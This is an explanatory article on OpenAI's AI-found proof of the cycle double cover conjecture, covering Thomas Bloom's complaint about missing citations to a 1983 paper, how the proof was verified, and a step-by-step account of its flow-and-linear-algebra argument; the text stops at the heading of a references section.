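# Thomas Bloom's criticism of the missing citations in OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture

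## The conjecture and OpenAI's announcement

The cycle double cover conjecture belongs to graph theory, the study of networks of points joined by lines. The conjecture is that in any network where no single line is the only connection between two parts, some list of closed loops uses every line exactly twice. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for at least half a century before *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, a three-page paper from the AI company OpenAI, settled it in July 2026. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the argument. The mathematician Thomas Bloom called the proof very nice but objected that the paper did not mention the earlier work from which its strategy came. His objection concerns credit and does not challenge the theorem.

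### Graphs, cycles and double covers

A graph consists of vertices (points) and edges (lines) that each join two vertices. The graphs here are finite, and two vertices may have more than one edge between them. A cycle is a closed loop that repeats no vertex or edge. A cycle double cover is a list of cycles in which every edge of the graph occurs exactly twice.

The corners and edges of a cube form a graph with 8 vertices and 12 edges. The border of each square face is a cycle of four edges, and every edge lies between two faces. The six borders therefore form a cycle double cover, with 6 × 4 = 24 edges in total, twice the cube's 12.

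The list may contain the same cycle more than once, and for some graphs it must. In *The cycle double cover theorem*, a guest post on the mathematics blog The Matroid Union, Johannes Carmesin gives the example of a bowtie, which is two triangles that share one corner. Its only cycles are the two triangles, so its only cover lists each triangle twice.

A bridge is an edge whose removal disconnects a part of the graph, such as a single edge between two otherwise separate squares. No graph with a bridge has a cycle double cover. Suppose that some cycle ran along an edge from vertex u to vertex v. The rest of that cycle would be a second route from u to v, so removing the edge would cut nothing off, and the edge would not be a bridge. A bridge therefore lies on no cycle at all, and no list of cycles covers it even once. The conjecture is that bridges are the only obstacle:

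Every bridgeless graph has a cycle double cover.

Much of the work on the problem concerns cubic graphs, in which exactly three edges meet at every vertex. A proof for bridgeless cubic graphs would prove the whole conjecture. A cubic graph is 3-edge-colourable if each edge can be given one of three colours so that all three appear at every vertex.

Zhang (2026), in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, calls the conjecture one of the central problems of graph theory and says it is about eighty years old. Oum (2026), in *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture by OpenAI*, attributes part of the interest in it to a stronger conjecture about drawing graphs on surfaces so that a cycle borders every region, which the new theorem settles for cubic graphs. Before July 2026, mathematicians had proved the conjecture for planar graphs (those that can be drawn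 on a flat sheet without crossings), for 3-edge-colourable cubic graphs, and for bridgeless graphs that contain neither the ten-vertex Petersen graph nor a version of it with extra vertices along its edges.

Proofs in this area usually work with even subgraphs instead of single cycles. An even subgraph is a set of edges that meets every vertex an even number of times. Any such set splits into cycles that share no edges. A walk along its edges can leave each new vertex by an unused edge, so it must eventually return to a vertex it has already visited, which closes a cycle. Removing that cycle leaves another even subgraph, so the process can be repeated until no edges remain. A list of even subgraphs that covers every edge exactly twice therefore gives a cycle double cover.

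Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reported that no more than eight loops are enough for any bridgeless graph, but the bound as Oum states it is eight even subgraphs, each of which may consist of many cycles. For example, a chain of five triangles, each sharing a corner with the next, needs ten cycles because every triangle must appear twice. It needs only two even subgraphs, because the whole chain is an even subgraph and can be listed twice. In August 2026, Oum still listed as open the separate conjecture that five even subgraphs always suffice.

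### Binary triples and flows

The proof labels edges with binary triples, which are strings of three bits. There are eight of them, from 000 to 111. Two triples add bit by bit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0 and 110 + 011 = 101. Every triple added to itself gives 000.

A nowhere-zero flow, in the sense used here, labels every edge of a graph with a binary triple other than 000 so that the labels at each vertex add up to 000. The word "flow" comes from an analogy with a network of pipes, where whatever enters a junction must also leave it. With ordinary numbers, each edge would need a direction to distinguish inflow from outflow. Directions make no difference here because a binary triple is its own negative.

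Take one vertex of a cubic graph and suppose that two of its edges have the labels 110 and 011. The third label must then be 101:

110 + 011 + 101 = 000.

The sum is 1 + 0 + 1 = 0 in the first position, 1 + 1 + 0 = 0 in the second, and 0 + 1 + 1 = 0 in the third. The three labels at a vertex of a cubic graph always differ, because two equal labels would cancel and leave the third edge with 000, which the definition forbids.

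These three labels are enough for a flow on the whole cube. The four edges that run from left to right get 110, the four that run from front to back get 011, and the four upright ones get 101. Each corner meets one edge of each kind, so the labels at every corner add up to 000. The edges with a 1 in the first position are the left-to-right and upright edges, which together form the borders of the front and back faces. In the same way, the second position gives the borders of the top and bottom faces, and the third gives those of the left and right faces. These six borders are the cycle double cover from the start of the section.

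In a flow on any graph, the edges whose labels have a 1 in a given position form an even subgraph, because the 1s at each vertex cancel in pairs. A nowhere-zero flow therefore gives three even subgraphs, and every edge belongs to at least one of them. On the cube, each edge belongs to exactly two, but only because each label contains exactly two 1s. An edge labeled 100 would belong to one of the subgraphs, and an edge labeled 111 to all three.

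Choosing better labels does not always help. Only three triples have exactly two 1s. If a flow on a cubic graph used only these, all three would appear at every vertex, giving a 3-edge-colouring of the graph. Some cubic graphs, such as the Petersen graph, have no 3-edge-colouring, and these were the difficult cases.

Kilpatrick (1975) and Jaeger (1976) independently proved the 8-flow theorem, which guarantees that every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero flow over the binary triples. The remaining step was to turn the flow into a cover when some edges have the wrong number of 1s. Geelen (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, describes OpenAI's contribution as exactly this step, which it accomplishes with linear algebra.

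### The announcement

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 for general use on 9 July 2026, after a limited preview. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published the same day, describes three models: Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. In the "Ultra" setting, several agents, each an instance of the model, work in parallel on separate parts of a task. The default is four agents, according to the release page, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). The company spread the rollout over 24 hours, which is probably why Scientific American dated the full release to Friday 10 July.

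The proof came out that Friday. Ethan Knight, a researcher at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the conjecture with 64 subagents in just under an hour. Scientific American reported that the company had timed the proof to the model's release.

OpenAI published the proof and a two-page document, *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*, containing the full instructions to the model. In the prompt, OpenAI defined graphs, bridges, cycles and covers, stated the conjecture in full generality, and made up to 64 agents available at a time. It also told the model to spend at least eight hours before giving up, although the model needed only about one hour.

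The OpenAI paper has ten references and lists "OpenAI" as its only author. A short statement on the use of AI attributes the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and the write-up to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which ran on the same underlying model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompt has the same byline, and neither document names the people who chose the problem, wrote the instructions or approved the text for publication.

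Mathematicians reacted within days. Noga Alon of Princeton University told Scientific American that the conjecture was well known and had received considerable attention over the years, and that the proof was surprisingly short. Bloom had posted a longer assessment on X on 11 July that included his criticism of the missing citations.

### The check of the proof

The first reports were cautious about whether the proof would hold. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* that full verification by mathematicians was still pending. In *AI solves 50 year old maths problem … in one hour!*, the Australian mathematics writer Adam Spencer called the result "currently a claim" and expected a verdict within weeks. The proof has since been confirmed. Carmesin addressed the question at the start of the Matroid Union post: "yes, the proof is correct."

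Specialists could settle the matter quickly because the proof is only two pages long and needs little beyond standard theorems and linear algebra with the numbers 0 and 1. Several of them worked through it by rewriting it in their own terms, which tends to expose gaps that a reader might skim over in someone else's notation. Geelen initially wrote his version, dated 20 July, to clarify the proof for himself, and he already calls the result a theorem in it. Oum prepared a version for advanced undergraduates. It treats the three edges at each vertex symmetrically, whereas OpenAI's proof singled one out, and it replaces the more abstract part of the linear algebra with an elementary fact about matrices. It uses only two older theorems without proving them.

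Hušek and Šámal (2026) soon built on the result in *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers*, using the system of equations at the centre of OpenAI's proof to count covers. They proved that a bridgeless, connected, 3-edge-colourable cubic graph with n vertices has at least 2^(n/2 − 1) different cycle double covers. The cube, for example, has 8 vertices, so it has at least 2^3 = 8 covers, one of which consists of its six faces. For their proof, Hušek and Šámal re-derived OpenAI's construction in terms of graphs drawn on surfaces and found that it also works in that form.

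Computers have also checked the argument. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Carmesin lists three independent versions in Lean 4: one of the core argument by Krystal Guo, one by Vaibhav Bajpai, Utku Okur and Carmesin, and one by OpenAI.

A successful check in Lean almost rules out an error in the reasoning, but, as Spencer points out, people must still confirm that the statement Lean checked is the conjecture mathematicians meant. If "cycle" were defined to include a walk along one edge and straight back, for example, every graph would trivially have a double cover, even a graph with a bridge, and Lean would accept the proof. This is quick to confirm for this conjecture because the statement depends on only a few definitions, which a reader can compare with the ones OpenAI printed in the prompt.

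## What Bloom praised and what he criticised

In his July thread on X, Bloom praised OpenAI's proof and criticised the paper that presented it. The Decoder, which quoted much of the thread, called it the most detailed public evaluation up to then. Bloom had spent more than three years recording which of Paul Erdős's problems are open and which have published answers. Nine months before the thread, he had publicly corrected an OpenAI executive on that question.

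### The keeper of the Erdős problems

Bloom works at the University of Manchester on arithmetic combinatorics, a field between number theory and the study of finite arrangements. He collects problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left thousands of questions in more than 1,000 papers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom began the list in early 2023 for his own use and put it online as erdosproblems.com, thinking perhaps nobody else would visit. By August 2025 he had catalogued nearly 1,000 problems, and the total has since passed 1,200.

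The site lists a problem as open if Bloom does not know of a solution, though someone may have published one decades ago. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, some only because a reader had come across an old proof.

That meaning of "open" led to a dispute in October 2025. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, and a colleague had been using the company's model GPT-5 to search the literature for forgotten solutions. Sellke posted that it had found solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and said all of them had been open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*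 and Futurism's *Do the Math*. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and Bloom had not known of them. Weil deleted his post.

Sellke and his colleague wanted references and got them, and it was Weil who claimed the results were new. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025) wrongly blamed the model, writing in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that it had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. It was also easy for people outside OpenAI to mistake a known result for a new one. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced an AI solution to Problem 333 on Bloom's site, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem himself in a 1977 paper.

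The cycle double cover proof is different because nobody had proved the conjecture before. This time, Bloom complained about missing citations for the origin of the method.

Bloom does not oppose the use of AI in mathematics. He used ChatGPT to write the code for his website. After an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, he and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another well-known conjecture. He had complained to Quanta Magazine about the spread of AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read, but that complaint does not apply to OpenAI's three-page proof.

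### A proof within reach since the 1980s

Bloom called the argument "a very nice proof", short and elementary, and thought someone could have discovered it in the 1980s. "Elementary" here means that the proof needs no advanced theory, not that it is easy to find.

The references in the OpenAI paper support his dating. The proof uses the 8-flow theorem from the mid-1970s, a 1954 result on flows by the graph theorist W. T. Tutte, and the reduction to cubic graphs, for which OpenAI cites François Jaeger's 1985 survey. The only later references are a 1987 letter about the history of the conjecture and a 1994 paper on a special case, and the proof uses neither.

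Bloom guessed that nobody found the proof for forty years because its decisive step involves a small twist that people would not expect to matter. The proof first chooses labels around each vertex separately, and a system of linear equations then determines whether the choices at the two ends of every edge can agree. Bloom imagined a mathematician who tries "the natural labelling", finds that the linear algebra fails, and gives up, having expected to fail anyway. The AI, he wrote, "does not get discouraged and keeps trying small variations".

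Bloom's guess that people tried the right approach but gave up on it is psychologically plausible. A failed system of equations rules out only one choice of labels, but anyone who already believes that such simple tools cannot solve a famous problem will probably take the failure as confirmation. Bloom said only that "one can imagine" this, and did not claim that any particular person had done it. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave Scientific American a somewhat different explanation, that a problem's reputation for difficulty leads experts and students to spend less time on it in the first place, and both explanations may be true.

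The other half of the guess, about the model's persistence, needs a qualification, because language models also give up on problems that appear hopeless. Barreto and his friend Liam Price found in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 made little progress once they told it that a problem was open, so they learned to prompt it as if the problem were easier. OpenAI's prompt similarly told the model to assume that a complete proof existed, and not to answer with partial results or explanations of why the problem is hard. Much of the model's persistence therefore came from the people who wrote the prompt.

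### How many problems are like this one

Bloom compared the result with the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points, among a given number in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. He wrote that both problems had turned out "much easier than expected" and had required no big new theories. He predicted that AI would settle more conjectures like these, for which existing theory is enough if someone has the patience and belief. But he thought such conjectures were probably only a small proportion of open problems, and that nobody could tell in advance which ones they were.

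Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto was less sure than Bloom that such problems are scarce. After the unit distance result, he told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that his guess was "they're actually not that rare." On 1 August 2026, three weeks after Bloom's thread, OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by an unreleased model named Astra. This confirmed Bloom's prediction that more results would follow soon. It doesn't settle his disagreement with Litt, because we can't tell how common such problems are from the successes without knowing how many problems were attempted.

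Bloom noted in a parenthesis that big AI companies are attacking many open problems at once "and only reporting the successes, of course". The OpenAI paper does not include the number of other conjectures the company had tried. A proof in under an hour would be less impressive if the same approach had already failed on a hundred other problems than if this was the first one OpenAI chose.

The remark is too sweeping as a statement about the whole industry. In May 2026 a team at Google DeepMind reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5 per cent. In January a larger group led by DeepMind had gone through 700 problems from Bloom's site, solved four and found old solutions to nine more. These rates fit Bloom's "small proportion", but they describe systems from the first half of 2026, and later systems could solve more.

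### The complaint about citations

The complaint itself takes up only a few sentences of the thread. As an argument it has five premises:

1. The core ideas of the proof go back at least to "Shortest coverings of graphs with cycles", a 1983 paper by Jean-Claude Bermond, Bill Jackson and François Jaeger.
2. The OpenAI paper does not mention that work.
3. The earlier work probably influenced the model.
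4. Someone who read only the OpenAI paper would credit the AI with the strategy.
5. AI-written proofs and papers often use ideas from the literature without proper citation.

Bloom concluded that the omission was "a shame".

The second premise is true. The ten references include Jaeger's 1985 survey and his proof of the 8-flow theorem, but not the paper he wrote with Bermond and Jackson.

Checking whether the core ideas go back to 1983 requires comparing the mathematics. The two works at least share a starting point. As Oum presents its main theorem, the 1983 paper also begins with a nowhere-zero flow over the binary triples, and derives from it seven even subgraphs that together cover every edge exactly four times. Bloom wrote "at least", which allows for older sources. He also referred to "these previous works", although The Decoder names only this one.

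Bloom was most cautious about influence, prefacing that claim with "I assume". He reasoned that such models generally start by finding and reading all the papers related to a problem. This usual behaviour is not evidence about this run, in which OpenAI's prompt forbade the model to look online for an existing solution.

Bloom's point about what readers would think is known only from The Decoder's paraphrase, but the OpenAI paper supports it. The paper credits the 8-flow theorem and the earlier partial results to the people who proved them. But its introduction names no precedent for "the key reduction", which turns the flow into a labelling of each edge by two triples. The statement on AI use comes directly afterwards and credits the whole proof to the model. A reader with no other source would naturally conclude that the reduction was entirely the model's idea.

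In his last premise, Bloom moved from one paper to a general habit, which he called "a frequent issue". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University had also noticed it, saying in May that OpenAI's unit distance proof did not credit very similar ideas in the literature.

Some of the argument's five premises matter more than others. Even if the model had never encountered the 1983 paper and had arrived at the same ideas independently, readers would still get a false picture of where the strategy first appeared, and a reference would correct it. Whether the 1983 paper influenced the model matters for the further charge that the model took the ideas from the literature. Similarly, OpenAI's proof would still lack a reference even if other AI-written papers had excellent citations.

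### What he did not claim

Bloom asked for a citation that credits the source of an idea or strategy, whether or not the proof's validity depends on that source. He did not claim that the proof was wrong or that OpenAI had used someone's theorem without a reference. A reader can verify every line of the proof without reading the 1983 paper, so the later confirmation of the proof by Carmesin and others does not affect his objection.

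Some retellings missed this distinction. King of Computer Media's *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra Solves 50-Year Graph Theory Problem* (2026) includes "doesn't cite any existing literature" among the problems Bloom pointed out in the proof. The proof does cite existing literature, with ten references, and Bloom complained that particular earlier works were missing.

The Decoder asked whether reasoning models merely recombine existing knowledge or create something new, and suggested that Bloom "seems to lean toward the former" for this proof. King of Computer Media repeats this without the "seems". Bloom's quoted words do not go that far. He wrote that AI-generated proofs take ideas and strategies from the literature, which is compatible with a new final step. His explanation of why people missed the proof even requires a new step, because it depends on a labelling that others had not tried.

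Jaeger knew the older ingredients as well as anyone, but he did not find the step that completes the proof. He was one of the two people who proved the 8-flow theorem, he co-wrote the 1983 paper, and in 1985 he published a survey of the cycle double cover conjecture, which was still open.

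## How the proof works

The step that Jaeger did not find turns a nowhere-zero flow on a cubic graph into a cycle double cover. It replaces the binary triple on each edge with a pair of triples, so that the edges assigned any given triple form an even subgraph. Every edge then belongs to exactly two of these subgraphs. Each vertex allows several choices of pairs for its edges, and OpenAI proves that some combination of choices gives every edge the same pair at both ends.

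The graph K4 has four vertices and an edge between every two of them, and it is small enough to work through by hand. Its vertices here are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and "12" stands for the edge between 1 and 2. Three edges meet at every vertex, so K4 is cubic.

### Reducing the problem to cubic graphs

OpenAI does not repeat the argument for this standard reduction. Kintali (2026) gives it in full in *Three-Bit Flows and Cycle Covers. Part I*, as part of a very similar proof developed with Codex in the same month.

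In any bridgeless graph, an edge from a vertex back to itself is a cycle on its own, so we can set it aside and add it to the final list of cycles twice. We can then ignore vertices that have no edges. Every remaining vertex has at least two edges, since a vertex's only edge would be a bridge.

The next step is to replace each vertex that has d edges with a ring of d new vertices, and attach each of the d old edges to a different one of them. For d = 2, the ring consists of two parallel edges, which count as a cycle. Every new vertex has two ring edges and one old edge, so the new graph is cubic.

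The new graph also has no bridge, because every edge lies on a cycle. Each ring edge lies on its ring. No old edge was a bridge in the original graph, so each lay on a cycle there. That cycle becomes a cycle in the new graph by going part of the way round a ring wherever it used to pass through a vertex.

If the new graph has a cycle double cover, shrinking each ring back to a single vertex gives one for the original graph. A cycle that lay within one ring disappears. Any other cycle becomes a closed walk that may pass through a vertex several times but uses no edge twice. The edges of such a walk form an even subgraph, which splits into cycles. These cycles still cover each edge of the original graph exactly twice. It is therefore enough to prove the conjecture for bridgeless cubic graphs.

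### Finding a flow

The 8-flow theorem guarantees that every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero flow. OpenAI uses the theorem without proving it, but Oum includes a short proof, taken from Jaeger, for graphs that stay connected when any two edges are removed. Oum first shows that it is enough to prove the conjecture for cubic graphs of this kind.

The proof uses spanning trees, which are sets of edges that connect all the vertices and contain no cycle. It adds a parallel copy of every edge to the graph, so that the graph stays connected after any five edges are removed. A theorem of Tutte and Nash-Williams guarantees that this larger graph has three spanning trees, no two of which share an edge. Each original edge has only two copies, so it belongs to at most two of the three trees.

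For each tree, there is an even subgraph that contains every edge outside the tree. Each outside edge forms exactly one cycle with edges of the tree, and the subgraph consists of the edges that lie in an odd number of these cycles. It contains every outside edge because each one lies only in its own cycle.

The three trees give three even subgraphs, one for each bit of the edge labels. An edge's bit is 1 if the edge belongs to the corresponding subgraph. At every vertex, the 1s in each bit cancel in pairs, so the labels there add up to 000. No edge gets the label 000, because every edge is outside at least one tree.

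A flow on K4 is easy to write down. Let x = 100, y = 010 and z = x + y = 110. Edges 12 and 34 get the label x, edges 13 and 24 get y, and edges 14 and 23 get z. Each vertex meets one edge of each kind, so the labels there sum to 100 + 010 + 110 = 000.

### From pairs of triples to cycles

Geelen treats the eight binary triples as eight colours. If every edge of a cubic graph has two different colours and each colour appears an even number of times at every vertex, then each colour appears on either none or two of the three edges at a vertex.

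The edges with a given colour then form an even subgraph. In a cubic graph, each vertex has either none or two of these edges, so the subgraph consists of separate cycles. Every edge has two colours, so it belongs to exactly two of the eight subgraphs, and the cycles in all eight together form a cycle double cover.

Conversely, every cycle double cover gives such a colouring if each cycle gets its own colour, although this may take more than eight colours. The colouring is therefore only a restatement of the problem. The flow narrows the search to colourings in which the two triples on each edge add up to that edge's label in the flow.

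### Choosing pairs around one vertex

Put the three edges at a vertex v in any order and call them a, b and c. Let x, y and z now stand for their labels in the flow. The labels add up to 000, so z = x + y. Choose any binary triple t and assign the pairs as follows:

| Edge | Label in the flow | Pair at v |
|---|---|---|
| a | x | {t, t + x} |
| b | y | {t + x, t + z} |
| c | z | {t, t + z} |

The triples t, t + x and t + z each appear in exactly two of the pairs, and the other five triples appear in none. The condition therefore holds at v for every t. Kintali pictures the three triples as the corners of a triangle and the pairs as its sides, since every corner of a triangle lies on two sides. The two triples in each pair add up to the edge's label. For edge b, (t + x) + (t + z) = x + z = y.

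On K4, use the order (x-edge, y-edge, z-edge) at every vertex and set t = 000 everywhere. Each x-edge gets {000, 100}, each y-edge gets {100, 110}, and each z-edge gets {000, 110}. Every edge has the same pair at both ends, and three colours appear:

| Triple | Edges that carry it | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 12, 23, 34, 14 | 1–2–3–4–1 |
| 100 | 12, 24, 34, 13 | 1–2–4–3–1 |
| 110 | 13, 23, 24, 14 | 1–3–2–4–1 |

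These three cycles of length four cover each of the six edges twice.

Everything matched because each edge had the same place in the order at both of its ends. Now swap the first two edges in the order at vertex 1, so that edge 13 comes before edge 12, and leave the other vertices alone. With t = 000 the pairs at vertex 1 still satisfy the condition there, but two of them no longer match the pairs at the other ends:

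| Edge | Pair at vertex 1 | Pair at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | {010, 110} | {000, 100} |
| 13 | {000, 010} | {100, 110} |
| 14 | {000, 110} | {000, 110} |

On K4 one could go back to the better order, but the difficult cases have no such order. If every edge of a cubic graph had the same place in the order at both ends, the places a, b and c would be a 3-edge-colouring, which some graphs, such as the Petersen graph, don't have. The proof therefore allows any order, and the task becomes finding a suitable t at each vertex.

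### One equation for each edge

A small piece of notation puts the three pairs into a single formula. Let g(v, e) be 000 if e is edge a or c in the order at v, and let it be x, the label of edge a, if e is edge b. The pair that vertex v gives to edge e is then

{t_v + g(v, e), t_v + g(v, e) + f(e)},

where t_v is the triple chosen at v and f(e) is the label of e in the flow.

Let e be an edge with ends u and v. The two triples in the pair at u add up to f(e), and so do the two triples in the pair at v. Two such pairs are identical if the first triple of one is equal to the first triple of the other or differs from it by f(e). Otherwise they have nothing in common. The ends therefore agree exactly when

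t_u + g(u, e) + t_v + g(v, e)

is either 000 or f(e). Write d_e for g(u, e) + g(v, e), and let ε_e be a bit that is 0 in the case of 000 and 1 in the case of f(e). The condition becomes

t_u + t_v + ε_e f(e) = d_e.

| Symbol | Meaning | Known or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| t_u, t_v | the triples chosen at the two ends of e | unknown |
| ε_e | 0 if the two pairs match in the order written, 1 if they match in reverse | unknown |
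| f(e) | the label of e in the flow | known |
| d_e | the sum of g(u, e) and g(v, e) | known |

A cycle double cover exists if the unknowns can satisfy this equation for all edges at once. Each equation between triples is three equations between bits. A cubic graph with n vertices has 3n/2 edges, so there are 9n/2 equations between bits. There are also 9n/2 unknown bits, three for each vertex and one for each edge.

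Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a solution. Adding the same triple to every t_v leaves the left-hand sides unchanged, so the equations are not independent, and some values on the right-hand sides would make them contradict each other. The proof has to show that the values d_e never cause a contradiction.

In the example with the swapped order, d_12 = 010, d_13 = 100, and every other d_e is 000. Keep t_2 = t_3 = t_4 = 000. The equations for the three edges at vertex 1 are then

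- edge 12: t_1 + ε_12 · 100 = 010
- edge 13: t_1 + ε_13 · 010 = 100
- edge 14: t_1 + ε_14 · 110 = 000

Setting t_1 = 110 and all three ε's to 1 solves them, since 110 + 100 = 010, 110 + 010 = 100, and 110 + 110 = 000. The other three edges keep ε = 0. The pairs at vertex 1 are now {100, 000} on edge 12, {110, 100} on edge 13 and {110, 000} on edge 14, which match the pairs at the other ends of those edges. The cover again consists of the three cycles of length four.

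Oum's version shows why changing the order is harmless. It gives each edge at v the pair formed by adding t_v to the label of each of the two neighbouring edges, so it needs no order. For any order in OpenAI's version, the eight possible values of t_v produce the same eight triangles as Oum's formula. Changing the order only changes which value produces which triangle.

The equations can have more than one solution. With the original order on K4, where every d_e is 000, another solution is t_1 = 000, t_2 = 100, t_3 = 010, t_4 = 110 and every ε_e = 1. The equations hold because t_u + t_v is the label of the edge between u and v. The colours 000, 100, 010 and 110 appear, and each marks a triangle, so the cover consists of the four triangular faces of a tetrahedron. Hušek and Šámal's lower bound guarantees at least two covers for K4, and this cover and the earlier one are two. They also showed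 that, once the order at each vertex is fixed, the bits ε_e alone determine the cycles. Changing ε_e switches how the two cycles through e continue at one of its ends.

### Why the equations always have a solution

If the system had no solution, some of its equations would add up to the false statement 0 = 1. This is true of any system of linear equations between bits, and it is a simple case of what mathematicians call duality. The usual way to solve such equations is to add them to one another so that the unknowns drop out one by one. This either leads to a solution or produces 0 = 1 as a sum of some of the original equations.

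The proof therefore only has to show that whenever all the unknowns cancel from a sum of equations, the right-hand side is 0. OpenAI does this step with dual vector spaces, while Geelen, Oum and Kintali use ordinary sums of bits, as the rest of this explanation does.

Each edge contributes three equations, one for each bit. Let a binary triple h_e record which of them are in the selection. For example, h_e = 101 selects the equations for the first and third bits, and h_e = 000 selects none. The dot product h · s of two triples is 1 if they both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise, so 101 · 110 = 1. The selected equations for an edge e with ends u and v add up to

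h_e · t_u + h_e · t_v + ε_e (h_e · f(e)) = h_e · d_e.

Add these sums over all edges. The unknown ε_e occurs only in the equations for e, so it cancels exactly when

h_e · f(e) = 0.

The unknown t_v occurs in the equations for the three edges at v, so it cancels exactly when

h_a + h_b + h_c = 000.

Assume that both conditions hold throughout the graph. The right-hand side is the sum of h_e · d_e over all edges. Since d_e = g(u, e) + g(v, e), this sum has one term for each end of each edge, and the terms can be grouped by vertex. At a vertex v, g is 000 on every edge except b, where it is x, so v contributes h_b · x, a single bit that OpenAI calls λ.

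The central claim of the proof is that λ is 1 if an odd number of the triples h_a, h_b and h_c differ from 000, and 0 if an even number do. To check it, write the condition h_c · z = 0 with h_c = h_a + h_b and z = x + y:

h_a · x + h_a · y + h_b · x + h_b · y = 0.

By the condition on the ε's, h_a · x and h_b · y are 0. This leaves h_a · y = h_b · x, so both equal λ.

If λ = 1, then h_a and h_b cannot be 000, because each has a dot product of 1 with some triple. Neither can h_c, because h_c · x = h_a · x + h_b · x = 0 + 1 = 1. So the number of triples that differ from 000 is three, which is odd.

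If λ = 0, then h_a, h_b and h_c all have dot product 0 with both x and y. Four of the eight binary triples have dot product 0 with x, and two of those four also have dot product 0 with y. These two are 000 and one other triple, w, so each of h_a, h_b and h_c is either 000 or w. Since they add up to 000, w occurs an even number of times, either zero or two.

The sum of the contributions of all the vertices has the same parity as the number of times an edge with h_e ≠ 000 meets a vertex. Each such edge has two ends and is counted twice, so the sum is even. This makes the right-hand side 0, so no selection of equations can add up to 0 = 1. The system therefore has a solution, and every bridgeless graph has a cycle double cover.

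K4 with the swapped order gives an example of the cancellation. Let h_e be 010 on edges 12 and 34, 100 on edges 13 and 24, and 110 on edges 14 and 23. This selection meets both conditions, since each h_e has dot product 0 with its edge's label and the three at every vertex add up to 000. On the right-hand side, edge 12 contributes 010 · 010 = 1, edge 13 contributes 100 · 100 = 1, and the other edges contribute 0, so the total is 1 + 1 = 0. If edge 12 kept the same d_e but every other d_e were 000, this selection would give 0 = 1 and there would be no solution. Changing the right-hand side can therefore make the linear algebra fail, as Bloom imagined happening with the natural labelling.

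The argument also depends on the labels having exactly three bits. With four bits, the case λ = 0 would leave three nonzero strings instead of one. These three add up to 0000, so all of them could occur at one vertex, and the number of nonzero strings would be odd even though λ is 0. Hušek and Šámal proved that every nonplanar bridgeless cubic graph has a nowhere-zero flow with five-bit labels for which the system has no solution. For planar graphs, the system has a solution for any number of bits.

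The argument proves that a solution exists without constructing one. Once a flow is known, though, a computer can easily solve the equations by elimination and read the cycles off the pairs.

### Eight even subgraphs, and perhaps five

There are eight binary triples, so the proof gives at most eight even subgraphs that together cover every edge exactly twice. Some may be empty. For example, the two covers of K4 above use three and four nonempty subgraphs. Each even subgraph may consist of many cycles, so the cover can contain more than eight cycles. The reduction to cubic graphs preserves the bound of eight because shrinking the rings turns each even subgraph of the cubic graph into an even subgraph of the original.

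A cubic graph without a 3-edge-colouring, such as the Petersen graph, needs at least five even subgraphs to cover every edge twice. If three even subgraphs cover every edge of a cubic graph twice, each edge is missing from exactly one of them, and colouring each edge by the subgraph that omits it gives a 3-edge-colouring. A cover by four also gives a 3-edge-colouring, because it can be reduced to a cover by three by combining the first subgraph with each of the others and keeping the edges that lie in exactly one of the two.

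Preissmann (1981) and Celmins (1984) independently conjectured that five are enough for every bridgeless graph. The conjecture was still open in September 2026, according to *A tris of perfect matchings in bridgeless claw-free cubic graphs* (2026). Some special cases are known. *Graph Puzzles III.1* (2026) proves it for cubic graphs with a dominating cycle, a cycle that contains at least one end of every edge.

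Hušek and Šámal restated the five-subgraph conjecture as a condition on the flow. To check the condition, one deletes every edge whose label starts with 1 and marks the vertices that had an edge labeled exactly 100. The conjecture holds for a cubic graph if and only if some nowhere-zero flow leaves an even number of marked vertices in each connected piece. The flow on K4 meets this condition, since deleting edges 12, 34, 14 and 23 leaves edges 13 and 24, each with two marked vertices. Nobody has proved that such a flow always exists.

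The five-subgraph conjecture is also equivalent to the claim that four perfect matchings can always cover all the edges of a claw-free bridgeless cubic graph. A perfect matching is a set of edges that meets every vertex exactly once, and a cubic graph is claw-free if every vertex has at least two neighbours joined by an edge. In October 2026, Zhou and Wang proved in *Covering Bridgeless Claw-Free Cubic Graphs with Perfect Matchings* that four perfect matchings can always cover at least 299/315 of such a graph's edges, or about 95 per cent.

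## The earlier work behind the proof, cited and uncited

OpenAI cites a source for every older theorem about graphs that its proof needs, but none for the strategy of building covers from flows, which mathematicians had used for decades. Bloom traced that strategy to the 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger. Hušek and Šámal instead trace it to a 1949 paper by Tutte.

### The ten references

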